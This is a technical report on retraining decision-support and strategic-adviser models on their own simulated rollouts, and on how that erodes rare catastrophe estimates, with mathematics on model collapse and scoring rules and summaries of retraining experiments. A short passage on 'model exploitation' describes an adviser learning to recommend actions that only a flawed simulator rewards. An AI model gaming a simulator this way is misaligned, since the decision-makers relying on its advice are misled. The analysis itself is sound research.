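# Training decision-support models on their own simulated outcomes: effects on rare-event estimates and strategic judgment

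## How a decision-support model comes to learn from its own simulations

A decision-support model produces forecasts or recommendations that inform a human decision. Weather services use such models to issue storm warnings, and armed forces are building them to compare plans. These models learn from examples of situations and how they turned out. When there are too few real examples, developers can add simulated ones. The simulator may itself be a model trained on the same real examples.

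This matters most for tail events, which are improbable and, in this setting, usually very harmful. It also matters for the adviser's strategic prior, its assumptions about how other actors will behave and how conflicts unfold before it sees any specific evidence. One model might initially assume that a neighbour massing troops means to invade, another that it wants a concession. Both the estimates of tail-event probabilities and these assumptions can drift when simulated outcomes replace real ones. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs the whole process with a strategic adviser and measures the drift.

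### One generation of the loop

In a hypothetical case, a government wants advice on border crises, one in a hundred of which ends in catastrophe, such as a war that kills tens of thousands. Nobody in the government knows this rate, but its analysts have an archive of 200 past crises, two of which ended in catastrophe.

Developers first fit a model to an archive of past crises, which records each crisis's opening position, the moves both sides made and the ending. They adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the recorded moves and endings. The fitted model can serve both as an adviser, which estimates the probability that a crisis ends in catastrophe with or without a proposed action, and as a simulator, which predicts what comes next from any position.

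Next, the analysts use the model to simulate crises. They give it an opening position, draw the next move at random from the probabilities it predicts, add that move to the position, and repeat until the crisis is over. Each simulated crisis is called a rollout. Because each step builds on the last, an odd move early in a rollout affects everything after it.

The next step is to decide which rollouts to keep and how to label them, which a person or a program can do. An analyst might discard the implausible ones, and a second model might grade each recommended action by how its rollout ended. The results of training depend heavily on this step. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and found that self-training works where the answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades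 where they can't. No such check exists for a border crisis, so if a rollout ends in peace because the simulator has the rival government wrong, no test will catch the error.

Finally, the analysts train a new model on the rollouts they kept, alone or mixed with the archive, and replace the old model with it. This completes one generation. The new model advises ministers and produces the next batch of rollouts. The loop is closed unless the analysts add fresh real data, such as records of each crisis as it ends.

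Actual systems may have only some of these parts. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype meant to suggest plans to small-unit leaders within six hours. Its agents learn by trial and error in a combat simulator, where squads of about ten soldiers fight in a mock village. Corbett left out vehicles, artillery and aircraft, and the simulated squads cannot send scouts ahead or fly a drone. The prototype is tactical, and its simulator is engineered, with combat rules built in. Its agents learn from simulated outcomes, but it does not have a simulator and an adviser that retrain on each other's output.

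### Why anyone builds such loops

Two catastrophes in 200 crises are too few to learn much from, and collecting more data would mean waiting for more catastrophes. Each crisis also happened only once, with one set of decisions, so the archive doesn't show what other decisions would have led to. A simulator removes both limits with little computation. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity to test forecasters. From one saved position, they could run 1,000 different futures in under two minutes on a single processor core, count how many contained a given disaster, and so estimate its true probability within the game. They suggest training forecasters in such worlds, including on rare events, with rewards based on the replayed outcomes. They write that it remains to be tested whether skill gained this way carries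 over to the real world.

The United States has announced plans in this general direction. In January 2026 its defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, published an AI strategy with seven flagship projects. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to accelerate AI-enabled simulation and "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", according to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The phrase is not defined, but it suggests that simulation results would feed back into system development and operations. A memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026) uses the same wording and sets a six-month deadline for a first demonstration. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes what appears to be the same project as an effort to promote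 AI in scenario planning.

The announcement and the memorandum do not identify the models that Ender's Foundry trains or the data it trains them on. The project is good evidence that a large institution wants feedback loops built around simulation, but it is no evidence that any adviser is learning from its own rollouts.

### Three sources of error

The loop can go wrong in three separate ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

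Because catastrophes are rare, a finite batch of rollouts can by chance contain fewer of them than the model's own probabilities imply, or none at all, and the next model learns from that batch. *Break Step* (2026) summarises the existing theory, which traces the problem to errors in each generation. These errors come partly from refitting to a finite synthetic sample and partly from the limits of the model class, meaning that the chosen kind of model cannot represent the true distribution however much data it gets. A batch can also contain too many catastrophes by chance, and an analyst who keeps the dramatic rollouts and discards the dull ones can push the apparent rate well above 1%.

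Optimisation causes a different problem, known as model exploitation. When developers train the adviser to recommend whatever turns out best in simulation, it tends to settle on actions that the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well. For example, if the simulated rival always backs down when troops cross the border at night, but the real one would not, the adviser will learn to recommend crossing at night. Running more rollouts reduces sampling error but does not fix this problem, because every rollout relies on the same wrong prediction.

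Simulated opponents also resemble the model more than they resemble people. This is deliberate in self-play, where an agent trains in games against copies or earlier versions of itself, but it also happens whenever one language model writes the moves of both sides. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that in open-ended wargames the model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulation. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are. The direction of the resulting bias depends on the model. One that tends to carry out its threats will produce many simulated wars, while one that tends to compromise will produce many settlements. Retraining on these outcomes treats the model's own habit as if it were experience.

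In a real system, the three would occur together. If the border adviser's estimate of catastrophe fell to 0.1% after five generations, nobody could tell from the number alone which of them caused the drop.

### Calibration, and how scores treat small probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. If the adviser is calibrated, about 20% of the crises to which it gives a 20% chance of catastrophe should end in one. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In the invented case, an adviser that gives 1% before every crisis is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't be used to tell a dangerous crisis from a safe one.

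Tail calibration is calibration measured only on rare or extreme outcomes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. For a quantity such as rainfall or deaths in a war, they check whether the forecaster has the right probability that the quantity passes a high threshold and the right distribution of how far past the threshold it goes. An adviser could be right about how often wars break out and badly wrong about their size.

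To compare forecasters, people usually reduce performance to a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The first is the excess Brier score, the part due to the forecast being wrong. The logarithmic score instead charges the forecaster −log₂ of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Its excess over a perfect forecast, in bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the forecast, an identity that Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location*, use to compare forecasts of rare weather:

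KL(*q*‖*f*) = *q* log₂(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*)).

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, but they penalize wrong forecasts very differently. If the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the excess Brier score is 0.009², or 0.000081, while the excess in bits is 0.0332 − 0.0129, or about 0.02. Other forecasts for the same crisis compare as follows.

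| Forecast (true probability 1%) | Excess Brier score | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.020 |
| 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.103 |

If an event happens in one of every hundred crises, a forecast ten times too low gets the same Brier score, on average, as one almost twice too high. A forecast of zero, which rules the event out, scores only slightly worse. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives a starker example: when an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero beats a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score, which seems too strong, since the true probability still gets the best score. But Lee and colleagues point out that when the forecast and the true probability are both between 0 and 5%, the error adds at most 0.0025 to the score compared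 with forecasting the true probability, so they grade rare-event forecasts in bits.

Even small differences like these can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and reliably prevents a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. If the catastrophe has a 1% probability, the expected loss without the precaution is 10 units, so the government should take the precaution. At 0.1%, the expected loss is only 1 unit, which is less than the precaution costs, so the government should not take it.

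Averaging over many questions hides the mistake further. Suppose the adviser also forecasts minor clashes, and gives 50% where the true probability is 60%. That error adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, as much as 123 tenfold underestimates of catastrophe combined. (Measured in bits, the two errors are similar in size, at 0.029 and 0.020.) A new generation could therefore get slightly better at forecasting minor clashes and much worse at forecasting catastrophes, yet have a better average Brier score than its predecessor. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports a related pattern in models trained repeatedly on model output, whose standard validation metrics at first hold steady while their predictive entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities, is already shrinking.

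*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) warns that the severe penalties from scoring in bits can make inference unstable, because people find it hard to assign accurate probabilities to rare events. Evaluators often cap the penalty. Lee and colleagues move every forecast into the range from 0.1% to 99.9% before taking logarithms, so an adviser that gives catastrophe no chance loses the same 0.02 bits as one that gives it 0.1%. Allen and colleagues extend an earlier proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of a quantity from a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour, so they check tail calibration directly.

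All of this assumes that someone knows *q*. Replays supply it in a game, but each real crisis happens only once. At a true rate of 1%, fifty crises will more likely than not include no catastrophe, so an adviser that keeps estimating 0.1% would seem accurate. Grading it only on the catastrophes that occur would reward whichever forecaster overstates the danger most. Replacing models quickly leaves even less evidence for judging each one. The Department of War memorandum calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and on that schedule few models would stay in service long enough to build a record on rare events.

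### What the evidence can show

Evidence about the loop as a whole is indirect. In nearly all the work Chen and colleagues surveyed, a person still audits the results, and they note that the most advanced practice, inside the leading AI companies, is visible only through what those companies publish. The evidence therefore has to come from neighbouring fields, each of which has some parts of the loop.

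Mathematical analysis can show how repeated refitting affects a rare outcome under stated assumptions, but not whether a given system meets those assumptions. Retraining experiments provide measurements. For example, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tracks a rare region of the data through several generations of diffusion models and other generators, but those generators are not used to give advice or compete against an opponent. Research on learned simulators and self-play does include decisions, and experimenters can test the resulting policy in the true environment or against unfamiliar players, but mostly in games and control tasks whose rules stay fixed.

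Tests of language models are closer to the subject of this report. Forecasting tests can show whether a model's small probabilities are too high or too low at a given time, but not whether training on simulated outcomes caused the error. Simulated crises reveal a model's strategic prior, but there is no record of what real leaders would have done in them. Weather forecasting has the most complete evidence, with learned models, long rollouts, and real extremes to compare them with. However, forecasts do not affect the weather, and the models learn mainly from records of actual weather.

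## Why repeated refitting loses rare events: the mathematics

The simplest version of the loop has one number, the adviser's estimate of how often a border crisis ends in catastrophe. Suppose this estimate starts at the correct rate, 1%, based on the archive. The analysts simulate *N* = 100 crises at that rate, and the fraction that end in catastrophe becomes the next model's estimate. Then they simulate 100 more crises at the new rate, and so on. No outside data enters the loop and nobody filters the rollouts, so only chance can change the estimate.

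Chance alone can reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe to zero. Starting from an estimate of 1%, the probability that all 100 simulated crises end peacefully is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next estimate is then zero, and it stays there because the model never simulates another catastrophe. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one catastrophe, which leaves the estimate at 1%, where it faces the same risk of falling to zero in the next generation. The remaining 26% is the chance of two or more catastrophes, which at least doubles the estimate. The chance that the estimate has reached zero is 53% by the second generation and more than 80% by the tenth.

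### Right on average, usually zero

If *p*ₜ is the estimate in generation *t*, the next batch contains *Np*ₜ catastrophes on average, so the expected value of *p*ₜ₊₁ is *p*ₜ. A process with this property is called a martingale. If many governments ran this loop independently, the expected average of their estimates would be 1% after any number of generations.

The individual estimates spread out, though. Because the count of catastrophes is binomial,

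E[*p*ₜ₊₁(1 − *p*ₜ₊₁) | *p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ² − *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ)/*N* = (1 − 1/*N*) *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ).

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) measures the variety of outcomes, and it is zero only when the model predicts catastrophe never or always. Its expected value shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/*N* in every generation, so every chain of models eventually ends in one of those two states. Because the average of *p* across chains stays at 1%, 99% of chains end with a model that never predicts catastrophe and 1% end with a model that predicts it in every border crisis. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that with any number of outcomes, only one eventually remains, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its original probability. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a simple statistical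 model of language trained only on its own output.

With *N* = 100, expected variety falls by only 1% per generation and takes 69 generations to halve. The same rate applies to common outcomes, such as minor clashes, which dominate any overall measure of variety. A check on the rollouts as a whole could therefore show little loss of variety long after catastrophes had disappeared from them.

The correct average across chains doesn't help much if a government relies on one model. After ten generations, the standard deviation across chains is 3.1 percentage points. Most chains are at zero, and the rest average about 6%, which keeps the overall mean at 1%. The precaution in the earlier example is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. A government whose chain is at zero drops the precaution, while one whose chain is still above zero is probably overestimating the danger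 several times over.

Consulting several advisers would help if their chains of refitting were independent, but they may not be. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) find in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* that models in a group become more alike when they train on one another's output. Agreement among such models is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

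Simulating more crises takes little compute and makes a 1% outcome much less likely to disappear, but rarer outcomes remain at risk. With 10,000 rollouts per generation, the chance of losing a 1% outcome in the first round is about 10⁻⁴⁴. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of disappearing in that round, about the same as a 1% outcome has with 100 rollouts. A real adviser also has to distinguish between kinds of crisis, and if 10,000 rollouts are split evenly among 100 kinds, each kind gets only 100. A neural network can share what it learns across kinds, so this calculation does not predict what any particular model will lose, but a large total number of rollouts does not by itself mean that rare cases are well covered.

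Larger batches also only delay the loss of variety unless they keep growing. In the border example, expected variety stays above zero only if the sum of 1/*N* over all generations is finite, so growing batches in proportion to the generation number is not enough, but slightly faster growth is. Any bias in the fitting makes this requirement stricter. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), where each refit adds a small bias that shrinks as the batch grows, batches must grow faster than the square of the generation number.

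### Shrinkage that more rollouts cannot fix

So far the analysts have sampled honestly, drawing each outcome with the probability the model gives it. Language models often don't work this way. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens their probabilities before each draw. At temperature τ, a model that gives an outcome odds of *o* generates it with odds of *o* to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.8 the power is 1.25, so odds of 1 to 99 become

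(1/99)^1.25 ≈ 0.0032,

and a 1% catastrophe turns up in 0.32% of rollouts. The next model learns that rate and shrinks it again, to 0.08%, and a third generation brings it to 0.013%. This happens even with infinitely many rollouts, and it happens to every chain in the same way, so averaging across governments is useless. After a single generation the estimate is already too low to justify the precaution.

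A temperature below 1 also exaggerates the probability of any outcome the model rates as more likely than not. If the adviser gives a certain kind of stand-off a 60% chance of leading to war, ten generations at temperature 0.8 raise that to 98%. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect, so at 1.25 the probability of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 2.5% after one generation. In practice, temperature acts on each word or move rather than on the final outcome, so its net effect depends on how catastrophes come about. If war takes several unlikely moves in a row, low temperature makes each of them less likely, but it could produce more wars if the simulation tends to reach positions where the model assigns war a high probability.

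Other common settings remove the tail entirely. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely options that together reach a chosen share of the probability. If that share is 95% and the model gives peace a 99% probability, no rollout would end in catastrophe. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a survey of the field, lists low temperature and tight top-p limits among the choices that prune tail events from the next training set.

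In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculate the effect of pruning when there are many rare cases. They assume that the *i*-th most common case has a probability proportional to *i* to the power −β, as word frequencies roughly do. A model trained on *T*₀ examples then reproduces only about the *T*₀^(1/β) most common cases. With β = 1.5 and a million examples, that is the top 10,000, and a successor trained on the model's output stops improving once it has learned them. If a small share π of the successor's training data is real, it eventually starts improving again, but only after roughly *T*₀/π examples, or 100 million if 1% of the data are real. The result applies most cleanly where each case has one right answer, as in arithmetic. The researchers find that the late recovery is weaker where the same case can end in different ways, as a border crisis can.

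### Adding new real crises

Suppose the analysts now take a share *a* of each generation's 100 training records from the current model and the rest from new real crises, which end in catastrophe at the true rate *r*. The expected new estimate is *a* times the old estimate plus (1 − *a*) times *r*, so any error in the average estimate is multiplied by *a* in each generation. An estimate that falls to zero can now rise again, because a real catastrophe can enter the training data.

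The spread of the estimates settles at a level that three terms determine. Call the long-run variance *V*. The next model inherits *a*²*V* from its predecessor, and the simulated and real crises each add sampling noise:

*V* = *a*²*V* + (*a*/*N*)(*r*(1 − *r*) − *V*) + ((1 − *a*)/*N*) *r*(1 − *r*).

The middle term uses the fact that *p*(1 − *p*) averages *r*(1 − *r*) − *V* once the mean has settled at *r*. Solving for *V* gives

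*V* = *r*(1 − *r*) / (*N*(1 − *a*²) + *a*).

For a true rate of 1%, the results are as follows.

| Synthetic share | New real crises per generation | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Generations with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1.0 points | 37% |
| 50% | 50 | 1% | 1.1 points | about 42% |
| 90% | 10 | 1% | 2.2 points | about 67% |
| 99% | 1 | 1% | 5.8 points | about 90% |

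When 90% of the training data is synthetic, the estimated chance of catastrophe is right on average, and no chain of refitted models loses the event permanently. But the model in use gives an estimate of zero about two-thirds of the time. Its estimates are as noisy as estimates based on only 20 real crises. Ten generations bring in 100 real crises, so analysts would get better estimates by keeping the records of all 100 and counting the catastrophes directly.

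That advice assumes that they can tell which records are real. *Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) studies the case where they can't. The estimator is given α, the real share of each batch, but not which records are real. As long as α stays above some fixed level, the best achievable error is within a constant factor of the best achievable with labels. If α shrinks towards zero, a batch of *n* records is typically worth about *n*α² real ones, instead of the *n*α it would be worth with labels. For 10,000 records of which 1% are real, that is on the order of one real record rather than 100. Simulated crises are easy to label when they are generated, but labelling them later may be impossible.

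Adding real data also doesn't restore the mean if the sampling is biased. If the analysts sample at temperature 0.8 with unlimited data and half the records are synthetic, the estimate settles at 0.58% instead of 1%. If 90% are synthetic, it settles at 0.12%, and the government again skips a precaution it should take.

### One real data point per generation

The last row of the table is close to a result in *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; a later version, with Di Sarra as a fourth author, appeared in *Physical Review Letters*). The paper analyses closed loops for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the yes-or-no distribution used for catastrophes, the normal distribution and the Poisson distribution for counts. It proves that when analysts fit such a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable,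 its summary statistics behave as a martingale and the closed loop collapses. Adding one real data point to every generation can prevent this, even if the number of simulated points is arbitrarily large.

Their formula for the long-run behaviour makes the probability of finding the model at parameters θ proportional to exp(−2*m* KL(*q*‖θ)), where *m* is the number of real points per generation, *q* is the true distribution and KL is the divergence used earlier to compare forecasts. For the border adviser with *m* = 1, this gives a beta distribution with parameters 0.02 and 1.98, which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The estimate is below 0.1% almost nine-tenths of the time and above 10% about 3% of the time. The real data prevent collapse in the sense that the model keeps moving, but its estimates are too unreliable for a minister to use.

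The other remedy that Jangjoo and colleagues consider is a prior, an assumption about the parameters that pulls each fit away from the extremes. In add-one smoothing, a familiar example, the analysts add one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary peaceful ending to every batch, so the estimate can never reach zero. But in a closed loop these imaginary records are the only steady influence on the estimate, and because half of them are catastrophes, they pull it toward 50%. The expected estimate climbs from 1% to 2% after one generation and to almost 10% after ten. Statisticians usually ignore a weak prior when data are plentiful, but they can't do so here because simulated data carry no new information that could outweigh it.

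A prior can also fail to prevent collapse. In the paper's Poisson example, the model predicts a count, such as the number of catastrophes in a decade, and the prior favours small values. Without real data, the predicted count still goes to zero. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) overstates the finding by claiming that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases", because in the paper the outcome depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, an article from Marsili's institute, adds the caveat that these models differ from realistic neural networks. The team has evidence of similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of network, and hopes to test larger ones.

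### How large a catastrophe: the Gaussian case

Catastrophes also differ in size. Suppose the adviser models the logarithm of a crisis's death toll with a normal distribution, and each generation re-estimates the mean and variance from 100 rollouts. Both estimates are unbiased, so each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one. Repeated multiplication by such a factor lowers the typical value. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original. With 100 rollouts, the typical variance falls by about 1% per generation, and the standard deviation halves in about 140 generations. The mean also drifts randomly. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with certainty, while the expected distance from the true distribution grows without limit.

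Results vary considerably from run to run. In SAS's *Fit, simulate, fit*, Wicklin starts with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 30. After 500 generations, one run has a standard deviation of about 4 and a mean less than half its starting value. Another run, with different random numbers, has a standard deviation of about 10 and a mean still near 125.

Narrowing a normal curve slightly makes outcomes in its tail much less likely. If the standard deviation falls by 10% and the mean stays the same, an outcome with a true probability of 1% drops to 0.49%, and one with a probability of 0.1% drops to 0.03%. But a normal curve, like most neural networks, never gives a large death toll a probability of exactly zero, so it can still produce outcomes that were missing from the last batch. The permanent loss of an outcome in the border example depends on estimating probabilities by pure counting.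 A network would more likely reduce the probability of catastrophe to a tiny value. This may make little practical difference, because at a probability of one in a million, batches of 100 would produce a catastrophe on average once in 10,000 generations.

### Keeping the old data

In all these versions the analysts throw away each batch after using it. If they keep everything, starting with the original real data, the error stops growing. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. With *T* records per generation and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error after *n* generations is

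σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

if each batch replaces the last, a result from earlier work, and

σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

if batches accumulate. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The reason is that batch *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives, so its noise enters the squared error with weight 1/*i*². Keeping the real data is essential to this. If the analysts train on purely synthetic sets that grow at the same pace, the error rises with the logarithm of *n*, slowly but without limit.

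Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound to exponential families and to logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes. After any number of generations, the accumulated pool is at least as informative as 6/π², or about 61%, of the original real data. If each generation's data replaces the last, that fraction falls to 1/*G* after *G* generations. They also simulate a scheme that needs less computation because it trains each model on a fixed-size random sample of the pool. Its error seems to level off somewhat above the error from training on the full pool, though they can't tell whether it eventually diverges.

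For the border adviser, the bound limits the error in the estimate but doesn't prevent the estimate from being zero. If the adviser starts with 100 real crises and 100 simulated ones are added in each generation, the standard deviation of the estimate never exceeds 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the real crises alone. Accumulation preserves any catastrophes in the archive, but there is a 37% chance that the 100 real crises include none. In that case the first model's estimate is zero, and no later batch ever contains a catastrophe. The squared error then stays at 0.0001, which is within the bound of 0.00016. With an archive of 200 real crises, the chance of starting without a catastrophe falls to 13%.

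The theorem of Dey and Donoho also requires a model of the right form and samples large enough for errors to be approximately normal. An estimate based on one or two catastrophes doesn't have normal errors. The regression result requires more records than parameters, but large networks usually have more parameters than training records.

### When the simulator is wrong from the start

The analysis since the discussion of temperature has assumed that the simulator's errors are random. Suppose instead that the simulator consistently understates the rate, giving 0.1% when the true rate is 1%, and supplies half of a very large training set. The fitted estimate is then 0.55%, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not correct it. If the synthetic share rises to 60%, the estimate falls to 0.46%, which is too low to justify the precaution.

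Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove the general form of this for linear regression. If a share *p*₂ of the data is synthetic and *c*² measures how far the synthetic relationship between inputs and outputs departs from the real one, the error is approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*₂²*c*²

when the number of records *n* is much larger than the number of inputs *d*. More data shrink the first term and leave the second alone. This is the basis for their striking claim that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that bigger training sets stop helping.

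The claim is correct, but the floor can be small. When synthetic data makes up 1% of the training set, the floor is *c*²/10,000. With σ² and *c*² both equal to 1 and 100 inputs, a developer would need a million records before the floor was as large as the ordinary error. Whether the floor matters depends on the quality of the synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of synthetic data does not necessarily hurt large language models, and that most of the benefit comes from rephrased natural text.

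Kanabar and Gastpar find that a steady share of real data is enough to preserve the benefits of scale. This is compatible with the 1% result because the synthetic data come from different sources. In the 1% result, the source has a fixed error, while in Kanabar and Gastpar's loop it is the latest estimate, which improves as real data arrive. Dohmatob and colleagues get a similar recovery when they repeatedly retrain the generator on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The initial error fades, leaving the ordinary error multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*₂²), the same factor as in the border adviser's long-run variance when *N* is large. Dohmatob and colleagues consider the procedure impractical because it needs a lot of labelled real data and does worse than training on the real portion alone.

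The fixed error is the more worrying possibility in a strategic adviser. A simulator in which the rival government always backs down will keep that flaw through retraining if no real crisis of the relevant kind occurs to provide correcting data.

### Why a stable adviser can still be badly calibrated

The theorems mostly define success as bounded error or continued variety, and neither guarantees calibration. For the adviser with 90% synthetic data, catastrophes follow 1% of the time whether it estimates 0% or 5%. Its long-run average is correct, but it is miscalibrated in every generation where its estimate differs from 1%. Its excess Brier score equals the variance *V*, about 0.0005, which again makes the forecasts of zero look harmless.

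All these results also assume that the real rate stays constant. If a new weapon raised it from 1% to 3%, the adviser with 90% synthetic data would need about seven generations, on average, to close half the gap. An adviser trained on an accumulated pool with no fresh real data would never adjust to the change. The stability that guards against collapse would then keep the adviser's estimate too close to the old rate.

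Estimating the size of catastrophes is even harder. Suppose that the logarithm of the death toll follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal, and that the adviser fits a normal distribution to unlimited data. It recovers the mean and variance exactly, and every later generation reproduces them, so there is no collapse by any definition. Yet the adviser's probability of an outcome at least five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million, while the true probability is about 1 in 600.

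## Experiments that retrain generative models on their own output

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known retraining experiment in *Nature* in 2024, in the same paper as their proofs. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the articles, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. This output was the same size as the original text and became the training set for the next generation of the model. The researchers continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

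They measured perplexity on real test articles. A model with a perplexity of 34 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, still far below 115. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse. But these models made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

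The researchers scored the generated passages with the first model, which was trained on real articles. Over the generations, a growing share of passages had high probability under that model, but later generations also produced some passages that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models were losing rare content from the articles and adding unlikely content that came from their own errors. If a border simulator changed in the same way, its rollouts would lose real routes to war and gain implausible ones, and the total rate of catastrophe could rise or fall.

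Part of the narrowing comes from the method used to generate text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which compares several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable. Like sampling at a temperature below 1, beam search favours likely text in every generation, and producing more text doesn't remove this bias. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the loss was due to chance.

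### Keeping the earlier data

Critics objected that developers do not discard all their real data whenever they train a new model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared discarding the data with keeping it by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each generation, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. The next model trained either on the new set alone or on all the sets so far, including the original. The results for their smallest model, with 9 million parameters, were as follows.

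| Training data | Temperature | Loss, 1st model | Loss, 4th model | Loss, 10th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic set only | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Synthetic only, in growing sets | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.18 | not run |
| Everything so far | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | not run |
| Latest synthetic set only | 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Everything so far | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not run |

The loss is the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms, averaged over the tokens in the test stories. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a typical probability of 16%, 2.91 to 5%, and 9.85 to about 1 in 19,000. Low temperature did far more damage than random sampling, as the arithmetic for the border adviser would suggest. Larger synthetic sets slowed the decline without stopping it. Keeping everything prevented it, and the loss even fell a little, perhaps because later models trained on more data for more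 steps. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests drift away from a starting point, whatever its source.)

A steady average loss, like a steady average Brier score, can hide a large error about a rare event. Suppose the border analysts kept every batch and generated rollouts at temperature 0.3, with batches large enough that sampling noise was negligible. A 1% catastrophe would almost never appear in the simulated batches, so its share of the training pool would be 0.5% for the second model, 0.33% for the third and 0.25% for the fourth. The third model's estimate would already be too low to justify the precaution, yet even the fourth model's error would add only 0.009 bits per crisis to its expected loss.

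Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress pictures into short codes and generate new pictures from random codes, on 200,000 photographs of faces, then retrained them on the generated images. When each synthetic set replaced the previous training data, the models ended up generating a single kind of face. When each set was added to the earlier data instead, the faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The same model could still reproduce glasses and hats when given a photograph that contained them, so it could represent details that it no longer seemed to generate. A decision-support model in this state might recognise a catastrophe in historical records but almost never include one in its simulations.

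Later work broadly supports the case for accumulation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in the three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. One setting was the further training of language models, for which they used Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings, and accumulation avoided it. For a normal curve and 100 records per generation, they prove that under accumulation the expected variance settles 1.6% below its starting value instead of going to zero. They also tested the scheme that Dey and Donoho simulated, which takes less compute because each generation trains on a fixed-size random sample of the pool. Its test loss ended up between those of replacement and accumulation and usually levelled off.

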